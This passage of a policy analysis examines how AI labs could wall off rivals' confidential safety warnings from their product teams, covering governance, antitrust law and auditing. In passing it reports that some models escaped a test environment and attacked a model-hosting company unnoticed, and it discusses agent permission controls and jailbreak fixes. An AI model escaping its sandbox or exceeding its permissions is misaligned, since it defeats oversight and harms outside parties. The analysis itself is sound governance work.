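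The difficulty starts if the red-teamers get the same result. Lab B then has a finding about its own model, which its staff would normally add to their list of known faults, to the tests they run on each new version, and to the evidence for the next release decision. A rule that covered only Lab A's message would not restrict these uses, so the barrier would also have to cover findings that the warning led to. It might have to do so for years, because a good test can stay in use that long.

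Lab B then has to choose a fix. Most of the options below appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the safeguard plans that Anthropic (2026) first set out in October 2024. The other two columns are inferences, because labs don't publish who does which job.

| Fix | Who would probably make it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ban attackers' accounts | Security staff | How to recognise the attackers |
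| Retrain a filter outside the model | Staff who maintain the filters | Examples of the attack |
| Change the model's standing instructions | Safety and product staff | A rough description of the flaw |
| Train the model to keep refusing | Staff who train the product | Examples, and how to check that useful abilities survive |
| Remove dangerous knowledge from the training data | Staff who prepare data for the next model | Which subjects to remove |

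A filter would be the quickest of these to improve. Anthropic planned to respond to new jailbreaks by retraining its classifiers, which are separate models that check users' requests and Claude's replies. If a fix wasn't ready immediately, the company would adjust Claude's instructions in the meantime. The people who do this need not work on the next product.

But a filter would leave the fault in place. Suppose Lab B's model gives in because it loses track of its instructions in long conversations. The same fault could lead it to delete a customer's files hours after the customer told it never to do so. To fix this, Lab B has to change how it trains the model.

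Labs usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in the same stage of training that teaches it to be useful, so a separate safety team would struggle to do the safety training alone. If it trained the model last, it might make the model worse at writing code, and the product team would have to test for that. Going first wouldn't avoid the problem, because later product training might undo the safety team's work. The Frontier Model Forum seems to accept that warnings must reach the people who fix the models, because it says its sharing brings together the teams that build technical solutions to these risks.

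Lab B could still keep part of the warning from the training team. Its safety staff could write 5,000 long conversations in which the model keeps refusing, and hand those over without the warning. The trainers would soon see which fault they were fixing, but they would not learn that Lab A's model had the same fault, when Lab A found it, or what else that model could do.

### Who would be above the wall?

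Someone then has to decide whether Lab B can release the repaired model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and also decides how much staff and money the safeguards get. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, partly to bring in fresh views. As a result, people who have read about dangerous capabilities may regularly return to other work.

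Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. The two also decide how the findings affect development and release. The officer reviews major contracts and monitors whether safety work has enough resources. In 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer.

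Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, according to Google (2026). A council of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements these reviews. Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety council led by Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and chief AGI scientist. The governance section of Google's safety framework doesn't name any of these bodies, so outsiders can't tell from it who would see a rival's warning.

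At all three companies, some of the people who judge how dangerous a model is also run the business or lead research. Lawyers are in a similar position. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its governance framework, and a lab's lawyers are likely to advise on product launches and contracts too. A bank executive who knows about a company's merger can stay out of decisions about its shares, but a lab's chief executive can hardly avoid deciding whether to release its main model.

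Some safety policies also make release decisions depend on rivals' progress. Anthropic has promised to delay a model that could automate AI research if it can't make a strong case that the risks are contained. The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic is holding back a model under this promise when a rival warns that its own unreleased model can do a research team's work. The warning would be evidence that Anthropic had lost its lead, and so a reason to end the delay. The Forum's published list of permitted uses is unclear on whether Anthropic could use the warning this way.

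OpenAI and Google need private warnings less for such decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The trigger is a public release. When Google weighs the added risk of releasing a model that criminals could misuse, it considers what other "publicly available models" can do. A barrier would be easier to maintain under Google's rule than under Anthropic's, because the people who approve Google's releases could follow the rule without knowing what a rival had said in confidence.

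### Decisions that reveal the secret

The people who approve releases could also reveal a warning through their decisions, as German banks' risk managers may have done by changing traders' limits. Suppose a rival tells Lab B that its unreleased model can attack computer networks for a week without help. Lab B's risk committee postpones a launch by six weeks, moves a dozen security researchers onto long-running agents, and takes 10% of another project's computing power to test them. Even though nobody quotes the warning, the director of the other project can see what the committee is worried about. If Lab B's own tests have found nothing alarming, the director can also guess that the warning came from outside.

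A lab can explain a decision to slow a model down more freely when the evidence is its own. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, citing its own tests and expert assessments. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model down. If the evidence had been a rival's confidential warning, OpenAI would have had to give its staff a vaguer reason or none, and either would have led them to guess at the real one.

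Lab B could reduce these signals by reserving computing power and staff for urgent safety work before any warning arrives, so that the safety side could investigate without taking either from another project. This would be expensive because some of the reserve would often do less valuable work. It also would not hide a postponed launch.

### The compartments labs already have

Labs restrict information internally, mainly to protect their own secrets. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls. Staff could work only on projects for which they had clearance, a practice known as "information tenting", according to The Decoder. While OpenAI was developing o1, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also kept some systems offline and introduced biometric access controls. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal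 security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company, who said OpenAI had sped up the changes after DeepSeek released a competing model that January.

This is good evidence that a lab can keep its own researchers out of a project, but weaker evidence that it could contain a rival's warning, because a flaw in long conversations may affect every model the lab is building. If every project needs the warning, separating the projects won't keep it from the people who train products.

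Anthropic's 2024 plans included several levels of clearance and separate permissions for each role to protect secrets such as training techniques. In July 2026 it also narrowed the readership of its unredacted Risk Reports. It had promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some information might be sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows.

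Two hundred readers is still a lot for a secret. Anthropic wants many readers so that employees can object if the public version leaves out something important. OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with limits for highly sensitive information. A barrier around rivals' warnings would conflict with these arrangements, which help staff hold their leaders to account. A lab could leave the warnings out of what it shares with staff, but then staff could not check a decision that depended on one.

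The governance sections of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google frameworks don't mention a barrier between staff who receive rivals' information and staff who train models. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* gives the same account, but both articles rely on reporting by Wired. A warning that safety staff pass up to Glaese therefore reaches an executive who is also in charge of research.

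The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this but doesn't dispute that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks. It says the leaders of this work report to its head of safety. According to The Next Web, a central risk team may file warnings that nobody acts on, while experts who work beside the engineers can get problems fixed. But it also says that no single team sees all the risks if the work is spread out. The change is mostly bad for an information barrier, because it puts the people who would understand a rival's warning next to the people who could profit from it.

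### Staff who change sides

No one seems to have published a count of how often staff move between safety and product work, or between labs. Most known cases come from OpenAI, whose staff changes get a lot of press coverage, so they can't show what is normal at other labs.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness. After about five months, Scandinaro moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. Nothing suggests that Scandinaro misused information. The case shows how quickly one person can move from a rival lab to a job dealing with dangerous capabilities, and then to another subject of great commercial interest.

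Reorganisations move whole groups at once. When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in 2024, it planned to distribute the staff "among other teams", according to Fortune (2024). *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the company disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and reassigned the members to other divisions. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, the chief futurist and a former leader of safety teams among those who left the company that summer.

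Even modest turnover could carry information across the wall. Suppose 20 people at a lab read a warning that stays valuable for nine months, and a quarter of the lab's safety staff move to product or research jobs each year. About four of the 20 would move while the warning was still valuable. A bank would impose a cooling-off period on them. A lab could do the same, but safety researchers might then avoid reading warnings that could delay their next job.

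### AI agents as carriers

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, now write much of the labs' code and do a growing share of their research. They could pass a secret across a barrier without anyone intending it. Suppose a product manager at Lab B asks an agent that can search files across the company to list everything that might delay the spring launch. The agent finds the red-teamers' notes and reports that the model fails in long conversations, "as at Lab A". The manager has learned a rival's secret without opening a restricted file or talking to the safety staff.

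That example is hypothetical, and the obvious remedy is to let an agent read only what the person using it may read. OpenAI's framework lists similar possible protections against a model that misbehaves, including restricting its credentials, limiting what it can retain, and logging all its actions in a database that nobody can edit. These controls would also help contain a rival's warning, if they worked. In 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Next Web reports that months passed before anyone noticed. A lab therefore can't assume that an agent will stay within the permissions it has been given.

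A secret could stay in a model much longer if the lab trained on it. Labs have good reason to train new models on their own code, documents and records of agents' work, since these show how skilled people solve problems. If that material included Lab A's warning, Lab B's next model might repeat parts of it to anyone who asked the right question. Lab B could try unlearning, which means further training to remove particular knowledge. OpenAI lists unlearning and filtering training data as possible ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but cautions that many of the techniques on its list need more research. Keeping the warning out of the training data would probably be safer, but staff would have to label the warning and every document that drew on it.

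Unlike people, agents can also be made to forget a secret. Lab B could give the warning to one agent on an isolated system, have it reproduce the flaw and write the 5,000 training conversations, and then erase its working memory. Fewer people would need to read the warning, but someone would still have to check the agent's work, and the conversations would still show the training team what the flaw was.

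Anthropic plans to go further with monitoring by keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. This could reveal that an agent on the competitive side had opened a rival's warning. But the logs might contain the warning too, so the AI that searched them and the staff who ran it would also be above the wall.

### Three possible layouts

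A lab could arrange its barrier in at least three ways. No lab has published results from any of them, so the comparison below is inferred from how labs work and what has happened in other industries.

| Layout | What the lab could fix | What would probably leak |
|---|---|---|
| A small sealed team reads the warnings | Attackers' accounts, filters and emergency plans, but the model itself only with outside help | Hints from decisions, from training examples and from staff who move |
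| Mixed teams read them under a use restriction | Almost anything, and quickly | The whole warning, to everyone working on the fix |
| An outside body holds them and sends out tests or advice | Flaws that a shared test can reveal, though each lab must make its own repairs | The subject of each test, and sometimes a good guess at the sender |

A small sealed team would suit warnings about attackers, because its members could block accounts and improve filters without telling the people who train the next model. The team would be less suited to handling the flaw in long conversations. It could write training examples, but if the trainers asked why a repair had failed, it would have to refuse to answer or bring them inside the wall. After a few such warnings, most of the senior trainers might be inside. The team could instead have its own trainers and computing power, but it would still have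 to work on the same model as everyone else.

Mixed teams under a use restriction are closest to what the Forum has described publicly. This layout offers the best chance of a good fix because the person who understands the flaw can talk to the person who repairs it. It also relies the most on people keeping a promise. A trainer who learns from the warning that a rival's model can work for a week has to keep that fact out of every later judgement about what to build.

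An outside body could keep more information from the competitive side. It could turn Lab A's warning into a test of long conversations and send it to every member without naming Lab A. Lab B would run the test, find the flaw in its own model and repair it. The Forum is already working to develop, host and distribute more safety tools. The body would need staff who understood the newest models, and the best of them might have come from a lab or hope to join one. Hackers would also be tempted to target it, because it would hold a list of weaknesses in all the members' models.

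Anthropic's plans for outside reviewers suggest that a lab might trust such a body with sensitive material. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They may see almost everything in a Risk Report, but they may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost. Anthropic may also give different sections to different reviewers. It calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations do this kind of work. Reviewing a report every few months is also much slower than passing on a warning about an attack already under way.

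Lab A could make all three layouts safer by splitting the warning. It could send Lab B's trainers a description of the flaw and some examples, and reveal what its unreleased model can do only to a sealed team or an outside body. This would work for the long-conversation case, because Lab B can repair its model without knowing how capable Lab A's is. But when the ability is itself the danger, as with a model that can attack networks for a week, Lab B's security staff could not prepare without knowing that such a model existed.

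## Would the law require a wall, and what would count as one?

No American or European law specifically requires an AI lab to keep a rival's warning away from its product staff. Competition law comes closest, because it restricts what rivals may tell one another. A bill that two US senators introduced in July 2026 would relax those restrictions for warnings about serious AI risks, but only for labs with internal controls on how they use what they receive.

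### Why competition law applies to a safety warning

Lab A, the sender of a warning, worries that Lab B will use it to compete harder, but competition authorities worry that both labs will compete less. Suppose both plan to release a new model in March, and in January Lab A warns that its own model is too dangerous to release before June. Lab B no longer needs to hurry and can cancel its planned launch discount, so customers will pay more even though the labs never agreed on anything. Keeping the warning from the people at Lab B who set prices and launch dates would protect both those customers and Lab A.

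In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, whatever the reasons for them. They usually judge an exchange of information by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits, so sharing a warning about a jailbreak is legally much safer than sharing next month's prices. Even Just Security's case for an antitrust exemption presumes that the law already permits some sharing about AI security risks.

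Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging some kinds of information, including intended prices and future product features that matter to consumers, can be illegal without proof that it affected the market. A private warning about an unreleased model might fall into this category, although a court would also consider its safety purpose. European courts presume that a company that stays in the market takes account of what it learns from a competitor. That presumption seems realistic, given how often judges in experiments failed to ignore evidence they had ruled inadmissible.

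The guidelines suggest that companies give sensitive information to an independent trustee or a "clean team", a small group that has promised secrecy and takes no part in commercial operations. A lab's security staff could probably form the clean team. A researcher who trains the next model would be a doubtful choice, because that work largely determines what the company sells.

Technical talks between engineers can also break the law. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The Commission accepted that some of the cooperation was legitimate, such as standardising the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank.

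### Why labs' lawyers hold back

In late 2024 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Those guidelines had recommended something close to an information barrier, suggesting, for example, that companies doing joint research could keep marketing staff out of it. Labs now have less official guidance on how much such a precaution would help them.

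A lab can ask either agency for an opinion on a planned exchange, but getting one often takes months, according to Just Security. In 2014 the agencies declared that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to companies sharing warnings of cyberattacks. They had issued nothing similar for AI when Just Security argued for the bill.

Lawyers disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that several routes are already open to them. The Frontier Model Forum's members have shared information since March 2025 without an exemption, so the uncertainty hasn't stopped them entirely. A lab may also use the uncertainty as an excuse not to help a rival. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that with legal protection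 companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too.

### What the July 2026 bill covers

Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill as S. 5105 on 23 July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about six kinds of AI risk:

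- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of those countries

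A warning that a model can attack computer networks for a week would clearly qualify. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and much of what they learned, such as how often a model refuses to answer or gives false answers, probably would not qualify.

The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 5105 (119th)*, lists it as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. If S. 5105 has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

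### What "reasonable internal controls" could mean

Under section 3(b), a company that receives information gets the exemption only if it uses the information for a security purpose and has "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. This would not require any lab to build a barrier. A lab without controls could still receive warnings, but it could not use the exemption as a defence in an antitrust suit. The plaintiff would still have to prove a violation. The sender would keep its protection, because section 3(b) applies only to recipients.

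The bill does not define "reasonable". Its wording somewhat supports access restrictions, because the controls must limit the extent to which information "can be used" for other purposes, and a researcher who has seen a secret can still use it after promising not to. But the controls only have to "limit" other uses, and a lab could argue that a written policy, training and discipline do that. It might point to a list of permitted uses like the Forum's. Courts have done little to clarify a similar standard in the securities rule on barriers.

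The bill does not provide for inspections, audits or certificates, so nobody would check a lab's controls in advance. A judge would examine them only if somebody brought an antitrust case, perhaps years after the warning.

Lab A, which has the most to lose from misuse, would get no new right to sue and would have to rely on its contract with Lab B or on trade secret law. Antitrust law would help little, because a recipient that uses a warning to build a better product is competing harder, which antitrust law generally encourages.

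### When a safety fix also improves the product

A lab that relied on the exemption would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with one of the listed risks. An action can partly serve other purposes and still meet the "exclusive" test, as long as they make up "not more than an insubstantial part" of it. The bill sets no percentage for "insubstantial" and provides no method for measuring it.

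Suppose Lab B spends $10 million fixing a flaw that makes its model help with weapons late in long conversations. The fix works, and it also makes the model reliable enough to bring in $50 million of new business. Because the test is about purpose, Lab B could argue that its engineers were thinking only about weapons and that the new business was a side effect. That argument would be much weaker if an email showed that a product manager had approved the budget because of the expected sales.

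It is also unclear which of Lab B's actions must pass the test. Perhaps only the exchange has to be for security, and Lab B is free to benefit in other ways afterwards as long as it has reasonable controls. Section 3(b) supports this reading, since it requires a security use but does not forbid other uses. But a court could also treat the later training as one of the "actions" whose purpose Lab B must prove.

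The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. Schiff and Banks offered an earlier version on 13 July as an amendment to the defence bill, with the same clause on internal controls. The amendment's definition of "exclusive purpose" applied to providing information or assistance (Congressional Record, 2026). The later bill's definition applies to "an action", which could include training a model. The senators may have changed the wording only because the later bill also directly protects agreements to delay AI, which involve more than exchanging information.

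### Agreed delays

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce one of the six risks. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for a reply, and the public would not see the notice.

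The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that violated antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their purpose. The government could also win by showing that the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith. Those risks might increase if two careful labs paused and a careless one took the lead.

The internal controls would do little to hide a delay from the people who had planned the launch. So when two labs agree to a delay, each lab's product and research teams learn something about the other's schedule that a barrier would normally keep from them.

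A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 shows why labs want protection for such agreements. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini allege that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, reducing the value of what they pay for. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day.

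The plaintiffs object to an agreement to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. The case may therefore never test whether labs can exchange warnings. The bill might not have protected the companies, because they would have needed to notify the Justice Department first. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that labs did not need to wait for one before starting work.

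### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The bill's sponsors say it follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange technical warnings about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The bill differs from that act in ways that matter for a barrier.

| | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may exchange | Signs of cyberattacks, defensive measures and related help | Information and help concerning six AI risks |
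| What the recipient must do | Guard against unauthorised access and obey the sender's lawful limits on use | Use the information for security and have reasonable controls on other uses |
| Exchanges expressly left unprotected | Prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive planning | Prices and costs |
| Agreed delays to products | No specific protection | Protected after notice to the Justice Department |

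The bill goes further than the 2015 Act by requiring controls on use inside the receiving company. But it omits the Act's duty to obey the sender's limits, which would have let Lab A set stricter terms that were binding under the statute. It also omits the Act's express exclusion for future competitive planning. That omission may have been necessary to protect warnings about unreleased models at all, since they can reveal a good deal about a lab's plans, but it also makes the internal controls more important.

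Schiff's office says the 2015 Act has been successful for a decade. That is some evidence that an exemption encourages companies to share. But a suspicious network address has little commercial value, so the Act's record is little evidence of whether companies would resist exploiting a more valuable secret. The Act also lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, before Congress extended it to January 2026 and later to 30 September 2026. New exchanges after that date will be protected only if Congress extends it again.

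### An exemption or official guidance?

The bill's supporters include Google, several AI safety groups and conservative policy organisations. In Just Security, people who advised the sponsors argue that the bill is needed because a statement from federal agencies would not stop customers or state authorities from suing. The September lawsuit makes that argument more persuasive. In the Office of Senator Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass accepts that information sharing between rivals can harm competition, but considers this exemption well designed to minimise the danger.

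Antitrust experts polled by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were more sceptical. Most of those who answered rejected a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. That expert also cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work.

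The Chamber did not publish how many people answered, and it asked about agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases. Someone who opposes an exemption for those agreements might still support one for warnings about attacks. Several respondents also wanted the agencies to issue opinions on particular plans, which would help with a standing arrangement between labs but usually not with an urgent warning.

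Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Yet in April it had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Much of the opposition is to agreements to slow development, so a bill limited to exchanging information might have a better chance of passing.

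### The White House commitments

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have meanwhile promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments from September, so missing one would not in itself break the law.

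None of these commitments, as announced, specifically covers information from rivals. A safety team could pass a rival's warning straight to the people who train the next model. The January standards could require a barrier or deal only with other matters, such as who may approve a release. Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Forum's sharing agreement and might receive warnings, but they are not among the six companies, so even a strict standard would not cover them.

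## How could a lab prove that its wall holds?

A standard for internal controls would help only if someone could check whether a lab met it. Suppose telling Lab B about a flaw is worth $20 million to Lab A, because an attack on any lab's model would bring bad publicity and new rules for all of them. If the warning reached Lab B's product teams, Lab A would lose $200 million in sales. Lab A should then send the warning only if it thinks the chance of such a leak is below 10%. Lab B's barrier may leak only 2% of the time, but if Lab A can't check it and guesses 15%, Lab A won't send the warning, and Lab B will get no benefit from the barrier it paid for.

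Labs currently have to rely on one another's assurances. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the Forum's legal and technical infrastructure protects members' intellectual property, but it does not describe a way for one member to check what happens inside another.

### How many decisions would a test need?

Regulators can look for leaks in a bank's trading records because each trade has a date, an owner and a direction, and there are many trades. Haselmann and colleagues had nearly 40,000 corporate events to work with. A lab makes far fewer research decisions, and each has many possible causes, such as a new paper, a failed experiment or a customer's complaint.

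As an illustration, suppose leaks affected a lab's research as much as they seem to have affected German banks' trading, where the rate of suspicious trades rose from 25.7% to 31.9%. After each warning, an outside examiner looks at what the lab does next. The examiner calls a decision suspicious if, say, the lab moves computing power towards the subject of the warning within three months. The number of decisions the examiner needs is:

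n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

p₀ is the normal rate of suspicious decisions, and p₁ is the rate when information leaks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the examiner an 80% chance of detecting a real leak. The table assumes a lab makes 20 relevant decisions a year, which is a guess because the Forum hasn't published how many warnings its members exchange.

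| Suspicious decisions rise from 25.7% to | Decisions needed | Years at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 31.9% (the German effect) | About 400 | 20 |
| 40% | About 80 | 4 |
| 50% | About 28 | 1.4 |

A lab that exploited most of what it received might therefore be detected fairly soon, but occasional misuse would be almost impossible to detect in time to matter. Pooling the decisions of all six Forum members would cut the 20 years to between three and four, though it would not show which member was responsible.

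Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the examiner knows the normal rate exactly. In Germany, random guessing gave a benchmark of 25%, but nobody knows how often a lab would have moved towards a subject without the warning. To estimate that rate from labs that had not received the warning, the examiner would need about 840 decisions from those labs and another 840 from labs that had. If every leading lab received the warning, there would be no comparison group.

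### When would a lab keep its promise?

Since statistics are unlikely to expose a lab that cheats occasionally, its rivals also need to know whether cheating would pay. A lab that cared only about money would honour its barrier when:

G < q(F + V)

G is the gain from misusing the information, q is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty, and V is the value of staying in the sharing group.

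In the bank cases, G for a German bank would be about €17.6 million a year, based on about €400,000 a quarter for each of eleven borrowers. If the bank had faced only a fine like Virtu's $2.5 million, it would have profited from leaking even if it were certain to be caught. With a one in ten chance of detection, F and V together would have to exceed €176 million. This comparison is only an illustration, because Virtu and the bank are different firms in different countries.

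Morgan Stanley paid much more relative to its gain, about $249 million over trades that had earned it about $138 million. On those figures alone, tipping off hedge funds would still have been worthwhile if the bank had thought its chance of not being caught was better than 45%.

Labs could raise V by sharing more useful warnings, but that would usually raise G too. V also matters little to a lab that expects a lead of a few months to decide the race.

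Rivals may also wrongly accuse an honest lab, because research decisions are easy to misread. If f is the chance of this, the condition becomes G < (q − f)(F + V). Suppose F and V add up to $500 million, a cheating lab has a 30% chance of getting caught, and an honest lab has a 10% chance of facing the same punishment. The threat then deters misuse worth up to $100 million, instead of the $150 million it would deter if f were zero. Evidence that clears honest labs therefore strengthens the deterrent, and lowering f by one percentage point helps as much as raising q by one point.

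### Logs, marked copies and staff records

The simplest evidence is a list of the people allowed to read a warning and a log of everyone who opens it. The sender could object to a name in advance, and an auditor could spot a product manager who had opened the file. Each reader would need a separate login, which Virtu's staff allegedly did not have. In guidance for companies planning a merger, the FTC also suggests preventing readers from downloading or emailing confidential files. These measures would not catch a reader who talks about the warning, photographs the screen, or uses what they remember.

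Marked copies could help trace a leak. The sender gives each recipient a slightly different version of the warning, perhaps with the examples in another order, and records the differences. If a passage later turns up in a sales presentation, the sender can tell whose copy it came from. The differences have to be harmless, because a false technical detail could ruin a recipient's repair. Paraphrasing removes most marks, and an AI model can paraphrase a page in seconds. Marks also can't help trace a leak if a research director takes only the idea.

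Marks would be more useful for finding out whether a lab had trained a model on a warning. The sender could include in the warning a long random string that appears nowhere else. Anyone with access to the recipient's next model could type the first half and see whether the model completed it. Makers of AI tests already put such strings in their files, mainly so that developers can filter the tests out of training data. If the model completed the string, that would be strong evidence that the warning had been in the training data, but a failure would prove little, since the lab might have deleted the string or the model might not have memorised it.

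Staff records can show whether a lab followed its rules on recusal and cooling-off periods. Unlike an access log, they would let an auditor check that nobody who read a warning in March had joined the product team by June. But someone in a cooling-off period can still drop a hint in conversation, and a chief executive can rarely recuse themselves.

### Recording research plans in advance

A lab could record its research plans before it opens a rival's warning. Each month its research director would list the lab's planned projects and the share of computing power each would get. The lab would send a hash of the list to an outside body and keep the list secret. Changing even one character of the list would change the hash, so the lab could not quietly rewrite it later. If a rival complained, the lab could show the list to an auditor, who would check it against the hash.

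Such records would be most useful for clearing honest labs. Suppose Lab A warns Lab B in May that Lab A's model can work alone for a week, and in June Lab B starts a project to build a similar model. If Lab B had already set aside 15% of its computing power for that project in its April plan, Lab A would have little reason to complain. If the April plan did not mention the project, Lab B should have to explain why it started the work. It might have a good explanation, because research plans change for many reasons.

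Lab B could try to protect itself by listing every project it might ever want in its plan. Requiring the plan to give each project a share of computing power would make this harder, because the shares must add up to 100% and an auditor can compare them with the lab's actual use. The plans would still not reveal subtler benefits, such as a warning that persuaded a director not to cancel a project. The lab must also file its plan before it reads the warning, so it needs a recent plan already on file when an urgent warning arrives.

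### Auditors and penalties

Outside auditors could check all these records. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors have no deadline for the audits themselves. An auditor who samples logs should find shared passwords and missing records. One who also interviews staff in private might hear about an odd conversation that no log recorded.

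An auditor could also create some of the events that a statistical test lacks by sending the safety team made-up warnings, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. The chief executive would have to agree to this. The auditor would then look for the invented details among product and research staff. If none of 30 such warnings left a trace there, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten such warnings does. The method would miss any leak that left no trace, and it would waste the time of people who may have a real emergency to deal with. Using genuine but minor flaws would reduce that waste.

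If a lab chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason not to look too closely. An audit firm that worked for two rival labs would also need its own information barrier, and the records of KPMG and PwC give little reason to trust such barriers.

Penalizing labs for a weak barrier would make audits a stronger deterrent, because nobody would have to prove misuse. Suppose a sound barrier costs a lab $5 million a year and an annual audit has an 80% chance of exposing a weak one. Any penalty above $6.25 million then makes the barrier worth building, even if misuse would be worth $300 million and almost impossible to detect. Labs could write such a penalty into their sharing agreement, for example by suspending a member that failed an audit. However, a lab would then have a reason to build only the protections an auditor can see. It could have perfect logs and locked folders while its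 safety team still talked about rivals' information with colleagues on other teams.

### How merging companies use clean teams

Companies planning a merger already exchange secrets under rules like these. To value the deal, each needs to know the other's prices, costs and plans, but they remain competitors until it closes, and it may never close. They often give the most sensitive information to a clean team.

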